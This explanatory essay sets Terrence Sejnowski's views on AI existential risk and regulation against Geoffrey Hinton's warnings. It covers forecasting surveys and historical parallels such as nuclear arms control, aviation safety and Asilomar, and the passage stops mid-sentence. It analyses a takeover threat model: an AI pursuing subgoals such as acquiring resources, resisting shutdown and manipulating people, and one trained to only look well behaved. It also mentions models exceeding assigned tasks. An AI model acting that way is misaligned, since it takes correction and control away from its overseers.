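# Terrence Sejnowski on AI existential risk and regulation

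## Who Sejnowski is and what he has said about AI danger

Terrence Sejnowski is an American computational neuroscientist who uses mathematics and computer simulation to study how brains work. He holds the Francis Crick Chair at the Salk Institute for Biological Studies in La Jolla, California, and is a professor at the University of California San Diego. In the 1980s he and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton invented the Boltzmann machine, an early method for training artificial neural networks. That work was part of the research that eventually produced ChatGPT and other large language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text.

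The people who built this technology now openly disagree about whether it poses an existential risk, meaning that it could one day cause human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Much of the dispute is about loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. People usually have in mind a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Misuse, which is harm done by people who use AI for bad ends, is a separate worry.

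Hinton left Google in May 2023 with serious second thoughts about his life's work, according to *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter* (Hamilton, 2023). *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the “Existential Threat” of AI* (Amanpour and Company, 2023) reports that he quit so that he could speak freely about the risks. Sejnowski, who calls Hinton a good friend, has not made a similar break. He has spoken about the danger mostly when interviewers raised it, and mostly in the weeks around the October 2024 publication of his book *ChatGPT and the Future of AI*.

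### From physics to learning machines

Sejnowski grew up in Cleveland and did graduate work in theoretical physics at Princeton, where he worked for a time on general relativity and also took classes in biology and psychology, as he recalled on the Salk Institute's podcast *Beyond Lab Walls*. A summer of neurobiology at Woods Hole led to a postdoctoral position at Harvard Medical School, and then to a first job in biophysics at Johns Hopkins. There he began working on neural networks, a subject that had been dormant for a couple of decades.

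The field had stalled on how to train neural networks with more than one layer of weights. A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit pushes another towards switching on or off. Training a network means adjusting these weights. This is manageable with one layer of weights, because the training examples show what each output unit should have done. But if there is a hidden layer between input and output, the examples don't show what its units should have done. Sejnowski recalled in UC San Diego's *The Brains Behind Today’s AI Revolution* that most researchers believed nobody could train such a network.

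The Boltzmann machine was a way round this. Its units switch on and off at random, with odds that depend on the weights and on what their neighbours are doing, so that over time the network wanders through many patterns of activity and visits some far more often than others. The aim of learning is to make the patterns it visits when left alone resemble the patterns in the data. Training alternates between two phases. In the first, the researcher fixes the visible units to a real example and lets the hidden units settle. In the second, the whole network runs freely. For each pair of connected units one then measures how often both are on together, and changes the weight between them by

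Δw = ε (p⁺ − p⁻)

where p⁺ is the frequency with the data held in place, p⁻ the frequency in free running, and ε a small step size. If two units fire together more often with real data than without, their connection grows stronger; if less often, it weakens. When the two frequencies match everywhere, learning stops.

The rule mattered because it works equally well for hidden and visible units. It also needs only information available at the two ends of a connection, which makes it easier to imagine in a real brain than most of its successors. But it was slow, and engineers train today's language models with backpropagation, a different procedure that Hinton popularised in 1986 with David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams. On Bloomberg's *How Chat GPT and AI interact with the World* (2024), Sejnowski credited "us" in the 1980s with developing all the learning algorithms now in use. If he meant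 Hinton and himself, that gives the two of them too much credit.

Sejnowski's best-known demonstration from those years was NETtalk, which began as a student's summer project in his laboratory. The network learned to pronounce sequences of letters, which is hard in English because the spelling has rules, exceptions, and rules for the exceptions. NETtalk did this with a single hidden layer, a few hundred units and tens of thousands of weights. Sejnowski now describes it as a premonition that networks would be good at language, although he says nobody at the time knew how large a network would have to be to solve the difficult problems.

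He went on to the Salk Institute, where he directs the Computational Neurobiology Laboratory. In 2024 he shared the Brain Prize, a leading award in neuroscience, with Larry Abbott and Haim Sompolinsky. He is also president of the foundation behind NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference. He therefore approaches the question of AI danger as a senior figure in the field and as a brain scientist who wants, first of all, to understand these networks.

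### The mirror hypothesis and the thin record of 2023

Sejnowski's main publication on chatbots from the year Hinton resigned is a paper about whether language models are intelligent. People who had talked at length with the early models disagreed sharply over whether the models understood anything. In *Large Language models and the reverse turing test*, Sejnowski (2022) proposed that part of the disagreement came from the people. In the Turing test, a human judges whether a machine shows human intelligence. Sejnowski's mirror hypothesis is that conversations with a language model also work the other way round, because the model's answers reflect the intelligence and beliefs of whoever is asking.

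*AI chatbot ChatGPT mirrors its users to appear intelligent* (Salk Institute, 2023) describes an exchange in which Sejnowski asked GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT, for the world record for walking across the English Channel. It answered 18 hours and 33 minutes. If the user first told it to answer nonsensical questions with "nonsense", it did so. The same network could therefore look foolish or sensible depending on its instructions. This is good evidence that a single conversation is a poor measure of what a model can do, but much weaker evidence that the intelligence on display belongs to the user, since the model already needed some way to tell sense from nonsense for the instruction to work.

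Sejnowski connects the mirror hypothesis to a modest kind of risk. A user who brings emotional or philosophical ideas to a chatbot will get emotional or philosophical answers, and may find them frightening. He compared chatbots to bicycles, which are wonderful if you know how to ride but end in a crash if you don't. Someone who doesn't know how to use a chatbot may be misled or drawn into a disturbing conversation. Chatbots can also strengthen a user's existing biases by mirroring them. In his published remarks on the hypothesis, Sejnowski does not go on to argue that a mirror has no aims of its own and so could never want to take control of anything.

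Sejnowski posted a preprint of the paper in July 2022, before ChatGPT existed and about ten months before Hinton left Google, so nothing in it can be a reply to Hinton. *Neural Computation*, of which Sejnowski is editor-in-chief, published the paper on 17 February 2023. His other known appearances from early 2023 also came before Hinton's warning, which became world news in May. On 1 February he was a guest on Eye on AI (2023), a podcast hosted by the journalist Craig Smith, where they discussed NeurIPS, deep learning and the brain. On 6 March the Salk Institute quoted him as calling our future with language models "bright" and himself "optimistic about where AI will take us". He seems to have made no prominent public response to Hinton's warning that year.

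The one hint of what he was thinking comes from a passage in his 2024 book. He rejects a moratorium (an agreed halt to research) and remarks that nobody expects an evil superintelligence "in the next six months". The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, had called for a six-month pause in an open letter in March 2023. The passage reads like a response to that letter, and he may well have drafted it while the letter was still in the news. But the book went to press in the summer of 2024, so the passage cannot establish what he would have said a year earlier.

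### The autumn of 2024

Most of what Sejnowski has said on the subject dates from about seven weeks in 2024. He had been publishing a series of posts alongside the book on his Substack newsletter, *Brains and AI*. Part 10, "Superintelligent AI" (6 October), is subtitled "Is AI an existential threat?", and Part 14, "How to Regulate AI?" (24 November), is subtitled "Balance Risks and Benefits". *Skeptic* magazine released a podcast episode, *From ChatGPT to AGI*, on 15 October, and its list of topics includes existential threat and the alignment problem (how to get AI systems to act on human values).

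His most considered statement is *Could AI Achieve Superintelligence?* (2024), an excerpt from the book that the technology website Built In published on 28 October, the day before the book's release. In it he says we should proceed "not with alarm but caution", the phrase that best sums up his attitude. He relies on a survey in which superforecasters, generalists with a measured record of accurate predictions, rated the danger far lower than AI experts did, but he does not conclude that the superforecasters are right. He writes that guesses made without data rest only on prior beliefs, and he admits that the reason for the experts' greater pessimism is unclear. He also calls it "probably a good idea" to imagine the worst cases and draw up contingency plans. He ends more combatively, remarking that there have always been naysayers and urging us to move forward optimistically.

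The next day, on Bloomberg radio, the hosts played a recording of Hinton explaining why AI systems might seek control, and then asked Sejnowski what the threat was. This is the only one of his interviews in which he was presented with something close to Hinton's argument. Sejnowski said that Hinton was one of the smartest people he had ever met and that if Hinton was worried, there was a concern, but he did not address the argument itself.

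A longer conversation from about the same time, CXOTalk's *AI, Deep Learning, and the Future of Work*, was for business executives and dealt mainly with jobs, data and medicine. Superintelligence came up only in passing, when Sejnowski said that AI was "in some way already super intelligent" because it can absorb more knowledge than any single person. That is a far weaker sense than the one that worries Hinton. He also called AI a tool, and said that ChatGPT has no internal life and goes blank when the dialogue stops. He expected later systems to generate their own activity, as a brain does when it plans or remembers, but thought this was probably decades away.

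In the same interview, Sejnowski came closest to describing a technical safeguard. He said that current training happens mostly at the start and then ends, whereas a child keeps learning from reward and punishment, and that language models would need the same lifelong correction to take on human values. He was answering a question about bias, so this is not a worked-out proposal for controlling a superintelligence, but he typically looks for answers in how brains develop. He had already discussed bringing human development into AI earlier that year, in Eye on AI's *Terry Sejnowski on Integrating Human Development Principles into AI Models*, and he returned to the programme on 22 November for another conversation about the future of AI (Eye on AI, 2024).

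### Has he changed his mind since?

There is little sign of it. His newsletter turned to other matters, with posts on AI's energy supply in January 2025 and on human memory that May. The most recent long interview is the Salk podcast, which Audible's *Terrence Sejnowski chats chatbots and what we can learn* (2026) dates to 25 February 2026. It was probably recorded in August 2025, because Sejnowski refers to the Brain Prize, which he won in 2024, as last year's and says his laboratory gave him a birthday party a couple of days before. His birthday is in August.

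When the host asked what he would say to people who feel anxious about AI, Sejnowski replied that all technologies can be used for good or bad, and that societies deal with this by setting rules, making treaties and teaching children what is acceptable. He did not mention superintelligence or Hinton's warnings. The only problems he discussed at any length were bias and hallucination, the tendency of chatbots to make things up. He was confident that researchers could solve hallucination because brains already have.

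Sejnowski often compares AI to early aviation, and the comparison changed between 2023 and 2024. In March 2023 he said that language models had reached the stage of the Wright brothers at Kitty Hawk, off the ground at low speed, and that "getting here was the hard part". In October 2024 he told Bloomberg that the most difficult problem in aviation had been control, making an aircraft go where you want without crashing, and that AI was going through the same thing. He made the point again on CXOTalk. He still described himself as an optimist, but his later comparison treated safety as a problem, which the earlier one had not.

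### What his position amounts to

Sejnowski neither dismisses the danger nor predicts it. He told Bloomberg that it is very difficult to know when a catastrophe might come, "if it ever will happen", and he has not put a probability on it in any of these interviews. When the host of CXOTalk treated him as a prophet, he said he was no better than the host at predicting the future, and perhaps worse. Given this uncertainty, he has no grounds for telling the public to relax, and on the whole he does not. He told Bloomberg that people should keep thinking along Hinton's lines and take precautions "so that it can't happen".

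He would rather leave most of that thinking to others. He said he is happy that someone is working on the worst case, because if nobody did and it came about, "we're in trouble". He focuses on understanding mathematically how the models work and on what else engineers could learn from the brain. Of the possible harms, he is most concerned about what he calls unintended consequences, effects of a technology that nobody foresaw, "even Jeff". This category is hard to argue with or plan for because it covers loss of control, misuse and much else, including some good effects.

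Sejnowski is more definite about the balance of good and harm. "Right now it looks like the good is way way ahead of the bad," he told Bloomberg, speaking of the impact on people, society and businesses. He was judging the present and the near future, and he immediately added that nobody really knows where the technology is heading. His optimism does not directly contradict Hinton's warning, because a technology can do a great deal of good for years and still carry a risk of disaster later. They disagree about how much weight an uncertain disaster should have today. Sejnowski thinks it justifies regulation, which he calls "absolutely essential", but does not justify stopping.

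## Loss of control: Hinton's argument, Sejnowski's answer and the forecasts

Hinton bases his worry about loss of control on an argument about goals. He starts from something Sejnowski also believes, that a neural network has no goals until people give it one. He doesn't assume that AI systems are malicious or conscious.

### How a harmless goal could lead to a loss of control

Hinton made the argument at a conference in May 2023, days after announcing he was leaving Google, as Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. He said that humans have built-in motivations, such as finding food and staying alive, and AI doesn't. But a system that does anything complicated has to break its goal into subgoals, which are intermediate aims towards that goal. If you ask an AI agent (a model that acts on its own over many steps) to organise a conference, you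 want it to work out that it needs a venue, a budget and some speakers.

A few subgoals help with almost any task, such as getting more money, computing power and access to other systems, or preventing anyone from switching the system off before it finishes. These are all forms of control. Hinton expects a capable system to notice that more control makes it better at nearly everything people ask of it, and so to seek more. In the recording that Bloomberg played to Sejnowski in 2024, Hinton said this would happen even if the systems had "no self interest". Researchers call the general idea instrumental convergence, because very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones.

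For this to become a disaster, people must also be unable to take back control, and the system must use that control in a way that harms them. Hinton argues that a system could stop people from taking back control by manipulating them. Models have learned about persuasion from an enormous amount of human writing, so a system that can't pull a lever itself could talk somebody into pulling it.

On the second, Hinton gave an example in a September 2026 interview with the *Atlantic*, described in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026). Someone tells an AI to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system might decide that the best way is to get rid of people, but a really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so they could live in a better world. So Hinton does not expect a superintelligence to misread its instructions.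 He worries that developers now build systems to achieve whatever goal they are given, with human well-being a lesser concern, and that even a benevolent system would often take over "because that's the way to get stuff done".

The argument explains loss of control better than it explains extinction. A system that ran the world well and kept everyone comfortable would still have taken control away from people, but we would need a further reason to think it would kill them. Hinton says it might derive subgoals that people stand in the way of. That is possible, but it doesn't follow from the usefulness of control alone. The argument also has a gap at an earlier step, the claim that a system would seek control at all. Seeking control takes effort and can fail, so a system with a small job, such as translating a letter, has little reason to try. The argument applies best to very capable systems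 with broad, open-ended goals.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus raised a different objection after Hinton told an audience in New York that companies were creating new "beings". He said they were creating "interactive fiction" trained to predict the language of real beings, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*. Lichtenberg thinks much of the urgency disappears if Marcus is right, but that is true only for questions about what AI systems experience. A system that writes programs and moves money in pursuit of a goal can do a great deal of damage without experiencing anything.

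### Why Hinton expects AI to outgrow us

Hinton's reason for expecting machines to become more capable than people is that identical digital networks can share what they learn. He explained how in a talk that Buntz (2024) covers in *The Godfather of AI weighs in on engineering controls for superintelligent AI*. When a network studies an example, the training program calculates a gradient, which shows how the error would change if each weight changed slightly. With N copies of the same network, each studying different data, engineers can average the gradients and make the same change to every copy:

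new weights = old weights − ε × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

Here g₁ is the gradient from the first copy, g₂ is the gradient from the second, and ε is a small step size. Every copy then benefits from the data all the others were trained on. People have to share knowledge by talking and writing, which is far slower. Hinton said thousands of copies could get thousands of times more knowledge into a system.

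Engineers already train large models this way. "Thousands of times" is probably too high, because different copies will often see data that teach much the same thing. The mechanism helps explain how a system could come to know more than any person, but Hinton needs the argument about subgoals to explain what the system would do with that knowledge.

### His probabilities and his latest position

Hinton puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within 30 years at 10% to 20%, as Lichtenberg reported in June 2026. That September, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said the figure was "not grounded on science" and that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. Hinton answered in October that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). He said you wouldn't get on a bus if you heard it had a 10% chance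 of crashing.

The bus analogy is a good answer to anyone who thinks a risk has to be likely before it matters, but it does little to answer Huang, who was disputing the 10%. A bus company could base such a number on past crashes. Hinton has no similar record to use, so his figure is a personal judgement.

Hinton has changed his mind more about what to do than about the danger. In May 2023 he said he had no simple solution. In August 2025 he proposed that companies give AI "maternal instincts", so that it would want to protect people as a mother protects her child. By late May 2026 he was saying that we could still make AI that cares about us but that nobody was putting much effort into it. His warnings have also become more urgent. In September 2026 he said that Congress might have only a year left to impose safety measures, and in October that humanity had "a couple of years to adapt".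 In November he and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave similar warnings in Toronto (Field, 2026, *‘Sock puppets’*). In an interview that month, he told Channel 4 News that an AI "Chernobyl" was coming (Kennedy, 2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*).

### Sejnowski's replies

Sejnowski first gives some weight to Hinton's worry, which many others share. In May 2023 the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying the world should treat the danger of AI wiping out humanity as a priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 researchers and executives signed it, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). Hinton also signed it. The signatures show that many people who know the technology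 well take the danger seriously. The statement gives no probability, so people with very different estimates could all sign it.

He is right that nobody knows when a catastrophe will come, or whether it will. ABC7 San Francisco found no widely accepted estimate of the timing and no consensus on the likelihood. But this uncertainty is not reassuring, because it gives us no reason to assume that a catastrophe would come late.

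Sejnowski's other replies come from his CXOTalk interview. He never offered them as a rebuttal of Hinton, but they are the closest he has come to one.

Sejnowski said that deep learning networks "don't have intrinsic goals the way that humans have goals", so somebody has to supply them. This does not answer Hinton's argument, because Hinton agrees with that and is asking what a capable system would do to achieve the goal it has.

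Sejnowski's own example shows why the problem remains. Suppose developers train a network for performance and then find that it treats people unfairly. They have to add fairness as a goal and decide how much it counts. One of the splits he mentioned was 90% performance and 10% fairness, which we can write as

score = 0.9 × performance + 0.1 × fairness

Training gives no weight to anything the developers leave out of the score, and may worsen it to improve what the score includes. If we want a system to leave people in charge, we have to train for that, find a way to measure it, and give it enough weight to prevail when it conflicts with the task. Otherwise, the system can fail to leave people in charge even if nobody gave it a desire for power.

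In the same interview Sejnowski praised developers for using reinforcement learning (training by reward and punishment) to teach models to break a problem into pieces and solve each in turn. He said this had raised performance on mathematical problems from 20% to 80%, and he expected it to help with any task that takes a sequence of actions. This skill is very close to the ability to form subgoals, which Hinton had feared someone would "wire into" these systems. In 2026 several leading companies reported that their models had gone beyond their assigned tasks, although in some cases people had also disabled safeguards.

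**Sejnowski argues that developers can train values into AI, as parents do with a child.** This is his best reply, since it at least proposes a way to make a powerful system safe. He thinks biases will be easier to fix in a language model than in a person, because "we engineered it, we can fix it". Hinton has come to make a similar comparison. In late May 2026 he asked whether you would use serial killers' diaries to teach your child to read, and said that developers should choose training data with the same care.

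The comparison with raising children has weaknesses. Children are born with brains that evolved for living with other people, and reward and punishment build on that. A language model starts without any of it, which is presumably why Hinton wants to build in something like an instinct. Parents also understand more than a small child does and can usually tell when the child is hiding something. People supervising a superintelligence would not have that advantage, and if they reward only what they can see, they may teach it to look well behaved. Having engineered these systems also helps us less than Sejnowski suggests, because engineers design the training process, which then sets the weights, and he said himself that researchers are only beginning to work out how information flows through the networks.

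Sejnowski predicted that self-generated thought is probably decades away. He meant a system that stays active when nobody is talking to it, and he may still be right about that. But Hinton's argument only requires a system that can pursue a goal through many steps, and progress there has been very fast.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks this with a measure called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025, five months after Sejnowski's interview. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer and harder tasks.

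A 27-hour horizon means that a model succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person 27 hours, though the model may finish much faster. Most of the tasks involve software and have answers that METR can check. The measure does not test whether a model would seek control, or whether it does anything when nobody has given it a task. But the results do show that models can carry out long pieces of work without an "internal life" of the kind Sejnowski was waiting for, so his estimate of decades is little comfort even if it proves accurate.

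### The survey behind his doubts

Sejnowski relies most on a comparison between AI experts and superforecasters. In the Built In excerpt from his book, he writes that *The Economist* asked 15 AI experts and 89 superforecasters about extinction risks, and that the experts' estimates were almost ten times as high as the superforecasters'. *The Economist* did report the comparison in *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?*, but the Forecasting Research Institute had collected the estimates in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

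The tournament ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before ChatGPT's release. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Sejnowski's figure of 89 superforecasters would leave 80 experts, but Rose Hadshar's overview, written with the institute, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. His figure of 15 may refer to the specialists in existential risk generally, whom the institute counted separately from the AI experts. Participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, and the institute paid bonuses for persuasive reasoning and for correctly predicting what other participants would say.

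In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* quotes the median estimates for AI from *The Economist*. Superforecasters gave a 2.1% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.38% chance of extinction, while AI experts gave 12% and 3%. The experts' estimates were therefore about six times as high for catastrophe and eight times as high for extinction, which roughly fits Sejnowski's description. Hinton's 10% to 20% is well above even the experts' median for extinction, and it covers a much shorter period.

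Sejnowski adds that the AI experts stayed pessimistic after they learned what the superforecasters thought, but he doesn't mention that the superforecasters were about as unwilling to change their views. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few people on either side changed their minds, despite the money on offer for persuading others.

### Guesses without data

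Sejnowski also has a more general objection, which is that people who guess without data can rely only on their prior beliefs. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, makes the point exactly:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence would be if the belief were true, divided by how probable it would be if the belief were false. With no evidence the ratio is 1, so the odds don't change. This applies to everyone, so if the experts' 3% is only a prior belief, the superforecasters' 0.38% is too, and Sejnowski can't use the objection to prefer the lower number.

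The tournament gives some support to his account of where the numbers came from. People who thought AI was dangerous also tended to give higher estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear war, which suggests that the estimates partly reflect general temperament. According to figures quoted in a reader's comment on the institute's announcement, experts put the chance of extinction through nuclear war at 0.55% and superforecasters at 0.074%. This sevenfold gap is almost as large as the one for AI, even though nuclear war is a subject with decades of history behind it.

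The choice of participants may also matter. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had been to a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that pays a lot of attention to existential risk. In a separate survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor of about a million when people answered in odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages. An employee of the institute thought the tournament's participants were less easily swayed by wording, but nobody had tested this. I would not put much weight on the difference between 0.38% and 3% when a change of format can shift estimates so much.

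Sejnowski goes too far, though, in saying that only prior beliefs are left when there are no data, because a good theory can justify confidence about something that has never happened. *The Economist* opens its article with Enrico Fermi offering bets, just before the first nuclear test, on whether the bomb would set fire to the atmosphere. Nobody had data on that, but the physicist Hans Bethe had calculated that it was almost certainly impossible. Hinton's argument is also a theory, but a far looser one. Nobody can calculate a probability from it, and the sceptics have no calculation like Bethe's either.

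### Who has been more accurate so far?

On Bloomberg, Sejnowski went further than in his book, saying that superforecasters are "much better" than experts at predicting whether and when a catastrophe might come. But nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction. Hadshar's overview also warns that there is limited evidence that superforecasters' skill extends to AI, the distant future or events unlike anything in the past.

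The institute has since compared the two groups on questions whose answers are now known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 of the 172 questions, all resolved by mid-2025, and finds that the groups did about equally well overall. On AI they did not. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probability that each group had given to what actually happened:

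| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The average was 9.7% for superforecasters and 24.6% for experts. Both groups expected too little, and the superforecasters were further off.

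The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts were also further off on machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. They had expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

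More recent forecasts about AI show the same pattern. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that those by superforecasters and the public were the furthest off. AI experts came closer but still expected slower progress than occurred. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

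This badly weakens the case for trusting superforecasters over experts on AI. It does not show that the experts are right about extinction. To see why, we can split the risk into three parts:

P(extinction) = P(very powerful AI) × P(loss of control, if there is such AI) × P(extinction, if people lose control)

Test scores and revenue bear mainly on the first part. Suppose that a superforecaster reached 0.38% by giving very powerful AI a 50% chance of arriving this century. If fast progress made that person certain it would arrive, the estimate would double to 0.76%, about a quarter of the experts' 3%. Becoming certain would raise the estimate to 3% only if the superforecaster had started with a chance of about 13%. Fast progress could also raise the second part, because it leaves less time to learn how to control these systems, but we can't work out by how much from a mathematics benchmark.

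The tournament's results suggest the same. The participants most and least worried about AI gave surprisingly similar answers to 45 shorter-term questions, so they mostly agreed about the next few years. The institute also found no significant link between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of existential risk. The next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

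## Historical comparisons and the case for regulation

Sejnowski wants regulation but is vague about who should be in charge. On Bloomberg radio in October 2024, the hosts asked whether the most powerful governments should set common standards through an international body. He answered that regulation was essential and should come from the people building the technology. He then mentioned government, whose business is protecting people, and added "we'll see how that plays out".

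Bloomberg's automatic transcript is garbled at this point, so Sejnowski's remark can be read in two ways. He may have meant that companies and researchers should write the rules, with government ready to step in if they fail. Or he may have meant that the people building AI should supply the technical knowledge and government should turn it into law. On the Salk Institute podcast he called for rules, treaties and teaching in schools, which fits the second reading better, since only governments can make treaties. He did not say in either interview what the rules should contain, who would check that companies followed them, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

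### The law he called obsolete

Sejnowski told Bloomberg that the UK had passed an AI Act that was about a hundred pages long, "incredibly detailed" and already obsolete. The UK has no such law, so he must have meant the European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024. Its first bans did not apply until February 2025, so he was judging the text rather than its effects.

His complaint does have some basis. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models during negotiations. In autumn 2025 the Commission announced that it would revise the Act, which was still not fully in force. Commentators saw pressure from the Trump administration behind the decision, according to The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026).

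The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that it postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The amendment also banned apps that create fake nude images of people, and this ban has applied since 2 December 2026. The EU needed less than a year to change a long and detailed law, which is slow by the standards of AI but shows that lawmakers can update such a law. If the commentators are right about the American pressure, politics also contributed a good deal to the delay.

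### His case against a moratorium

In his book, Sejnowski makes three arguments against a moratorium. First, people can think through dangerous scenarios without stopping research, and many already do. Second, if researchers in the western hemisphere stopped, those in many other countries would carry on. He follows this with a passage on AI in air combat, which suggests he has military rivals in mind. Third, he argues that nobody expects an evil superintelligence within six months.

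The six-month figure comes from the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023. Its signatories wanted AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for six months. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the pause would not halt all AI research or the use of systems already on the market. Blue and Hogan (2024) point out in *Getting democracy wrong* that the purpose was to give labs and outside experts time to write and implement safety protocols.

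Sejnowski's remark about the next six months is true but doesn't answer the letter. The signatories proposed six months because they thought the safety work would take that long, not because they expected a superintelligence to arrive in that time.

His claim that the thinking can go on without a pause in development is better supported. No lab paused, and Anthropic and OpenAI both published safety frameworks before the end of 2023. But if the technology moves so fast that rules are obsolete when they arrive, as he complains about the AI Act, that is a reason to slow it down while people write the rules.

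His best argument is about other countries. If only some developers pause, they lose their lead, and the pause may do little for safety. But in 2023 very few companies could train a model more powerful than GPT-4, and most were American, so a short pause would have needed fewer participants than his phrase "all the AI researchers" suggests. Getting even those few to agree was hard. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* notes that Elon Musk signed the letter and then started his own AI company.

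### Nuclear weapons and the internet

Sejnowski reasons that people have brought nuclear weapons under control and are getting used to the internet, so they "should be able to live with AI". Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but this is weaker evidence of control than it sounds. Suppose the chance of nuclear war were the same every year, and call it p. The chance of getting through 80 years without one would be

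(1 − p)⁸⁰

If the annual risk of nuclear war were 1%, the chance of going eighty years without one would be about 45%. If the risk were 0.1%, the chance would be about 92%. Eighty years without a nuclear war therefore favour the lower risk over the higher by only about two to one. Some of those years also included very close calls. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had to decide whether the report was real. He judged it a false alarm.

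Where control of nuclear weapons has worked, governments have achieved it through treaties and inspections. This was easier because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and to hide. Anyone can copy a trained AI model in minutes, although the chips needed to train the largest ones are scarce enough to track.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union also tried a moratorium on nuclear testing, starting in late 1958. France, which had not joined, tested its first bomb in 1960, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961. Sejnowski would predict this outcome. Yet in 1963 the three original countries signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except underground ones, so the failed pause did not rule out a lasting agreement.

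Sejnowski quotes J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that when scientists see something "technically sweet" they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after it works. The quotation is an odd choice for Sejnowski, who wants the people building AI to write the rules for it.

The comparison with the internet supports Sejnowski's worry about unintended consequences better than it supports his optimism. The internet's designers did not foresee fake news, and he told Bloomberg that its biggest effects came well after its first ten years. If AI follows the same course, we can infer little about its later harms from its good record so far. People can adapt to the internet because its harms have left them able to respond, whereas a loss of control over AI would, by definition, leave them unable to.

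### Who made flying safe?

When Sejnowski compares AI to early aviation, he stresses that the hardest problem was control. The Wright brothers solved it by working out how to steer an aircraft in all three dimensions. But flying remained dangerous for decades, and engineers did not make it safe by themselves.

In the United States, the aviation industry asked for federal rules, partly because crashes frightened customers away. Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in 1926, and the government began licensing pilots, certifying aircraft and investigating accidents. In 1944, governments agreed to set common international standards. After two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, killing 128 people, Congress created what is now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

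Manufacturers still do much of the checking, and the Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger in that. The FAA had delegated much of the aircraft's certification to Boeing employees. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019 after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down, and 346 people died. A congressional investigation found that Boeing had concealed important information about the software from the FAA.

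Aviation therefore offers good support for Sejnowski's view that regulation is essential and that regulators need the builders' knowledge, but little for leaving the builders in charge. Flying also became safe partly because investigators studied each crash and regulators changed the rules before the next one. That approach should work for many AI failures, but not for one that kills everyone or can't be reversed.

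### The moratorium before Asilomar

On Bloomberg, Sejnowski used the 1975 Asilomar conference in California as his model for AI regulation. Biologists there agreed on safety rules for recombinant DNA, which is DNA spliced together from different organisms. "I think we need to do the same," he said. He did not mention that the biologists had first stopped some of their experiments.

In 1971, Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to splice bacterial genes into SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, heard about the plan from one of Berg's students and telephoned Berg. Pollack feared that the virus's genes could end up in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition". Berg asked other scientists what they thought and put off that part of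 the work.

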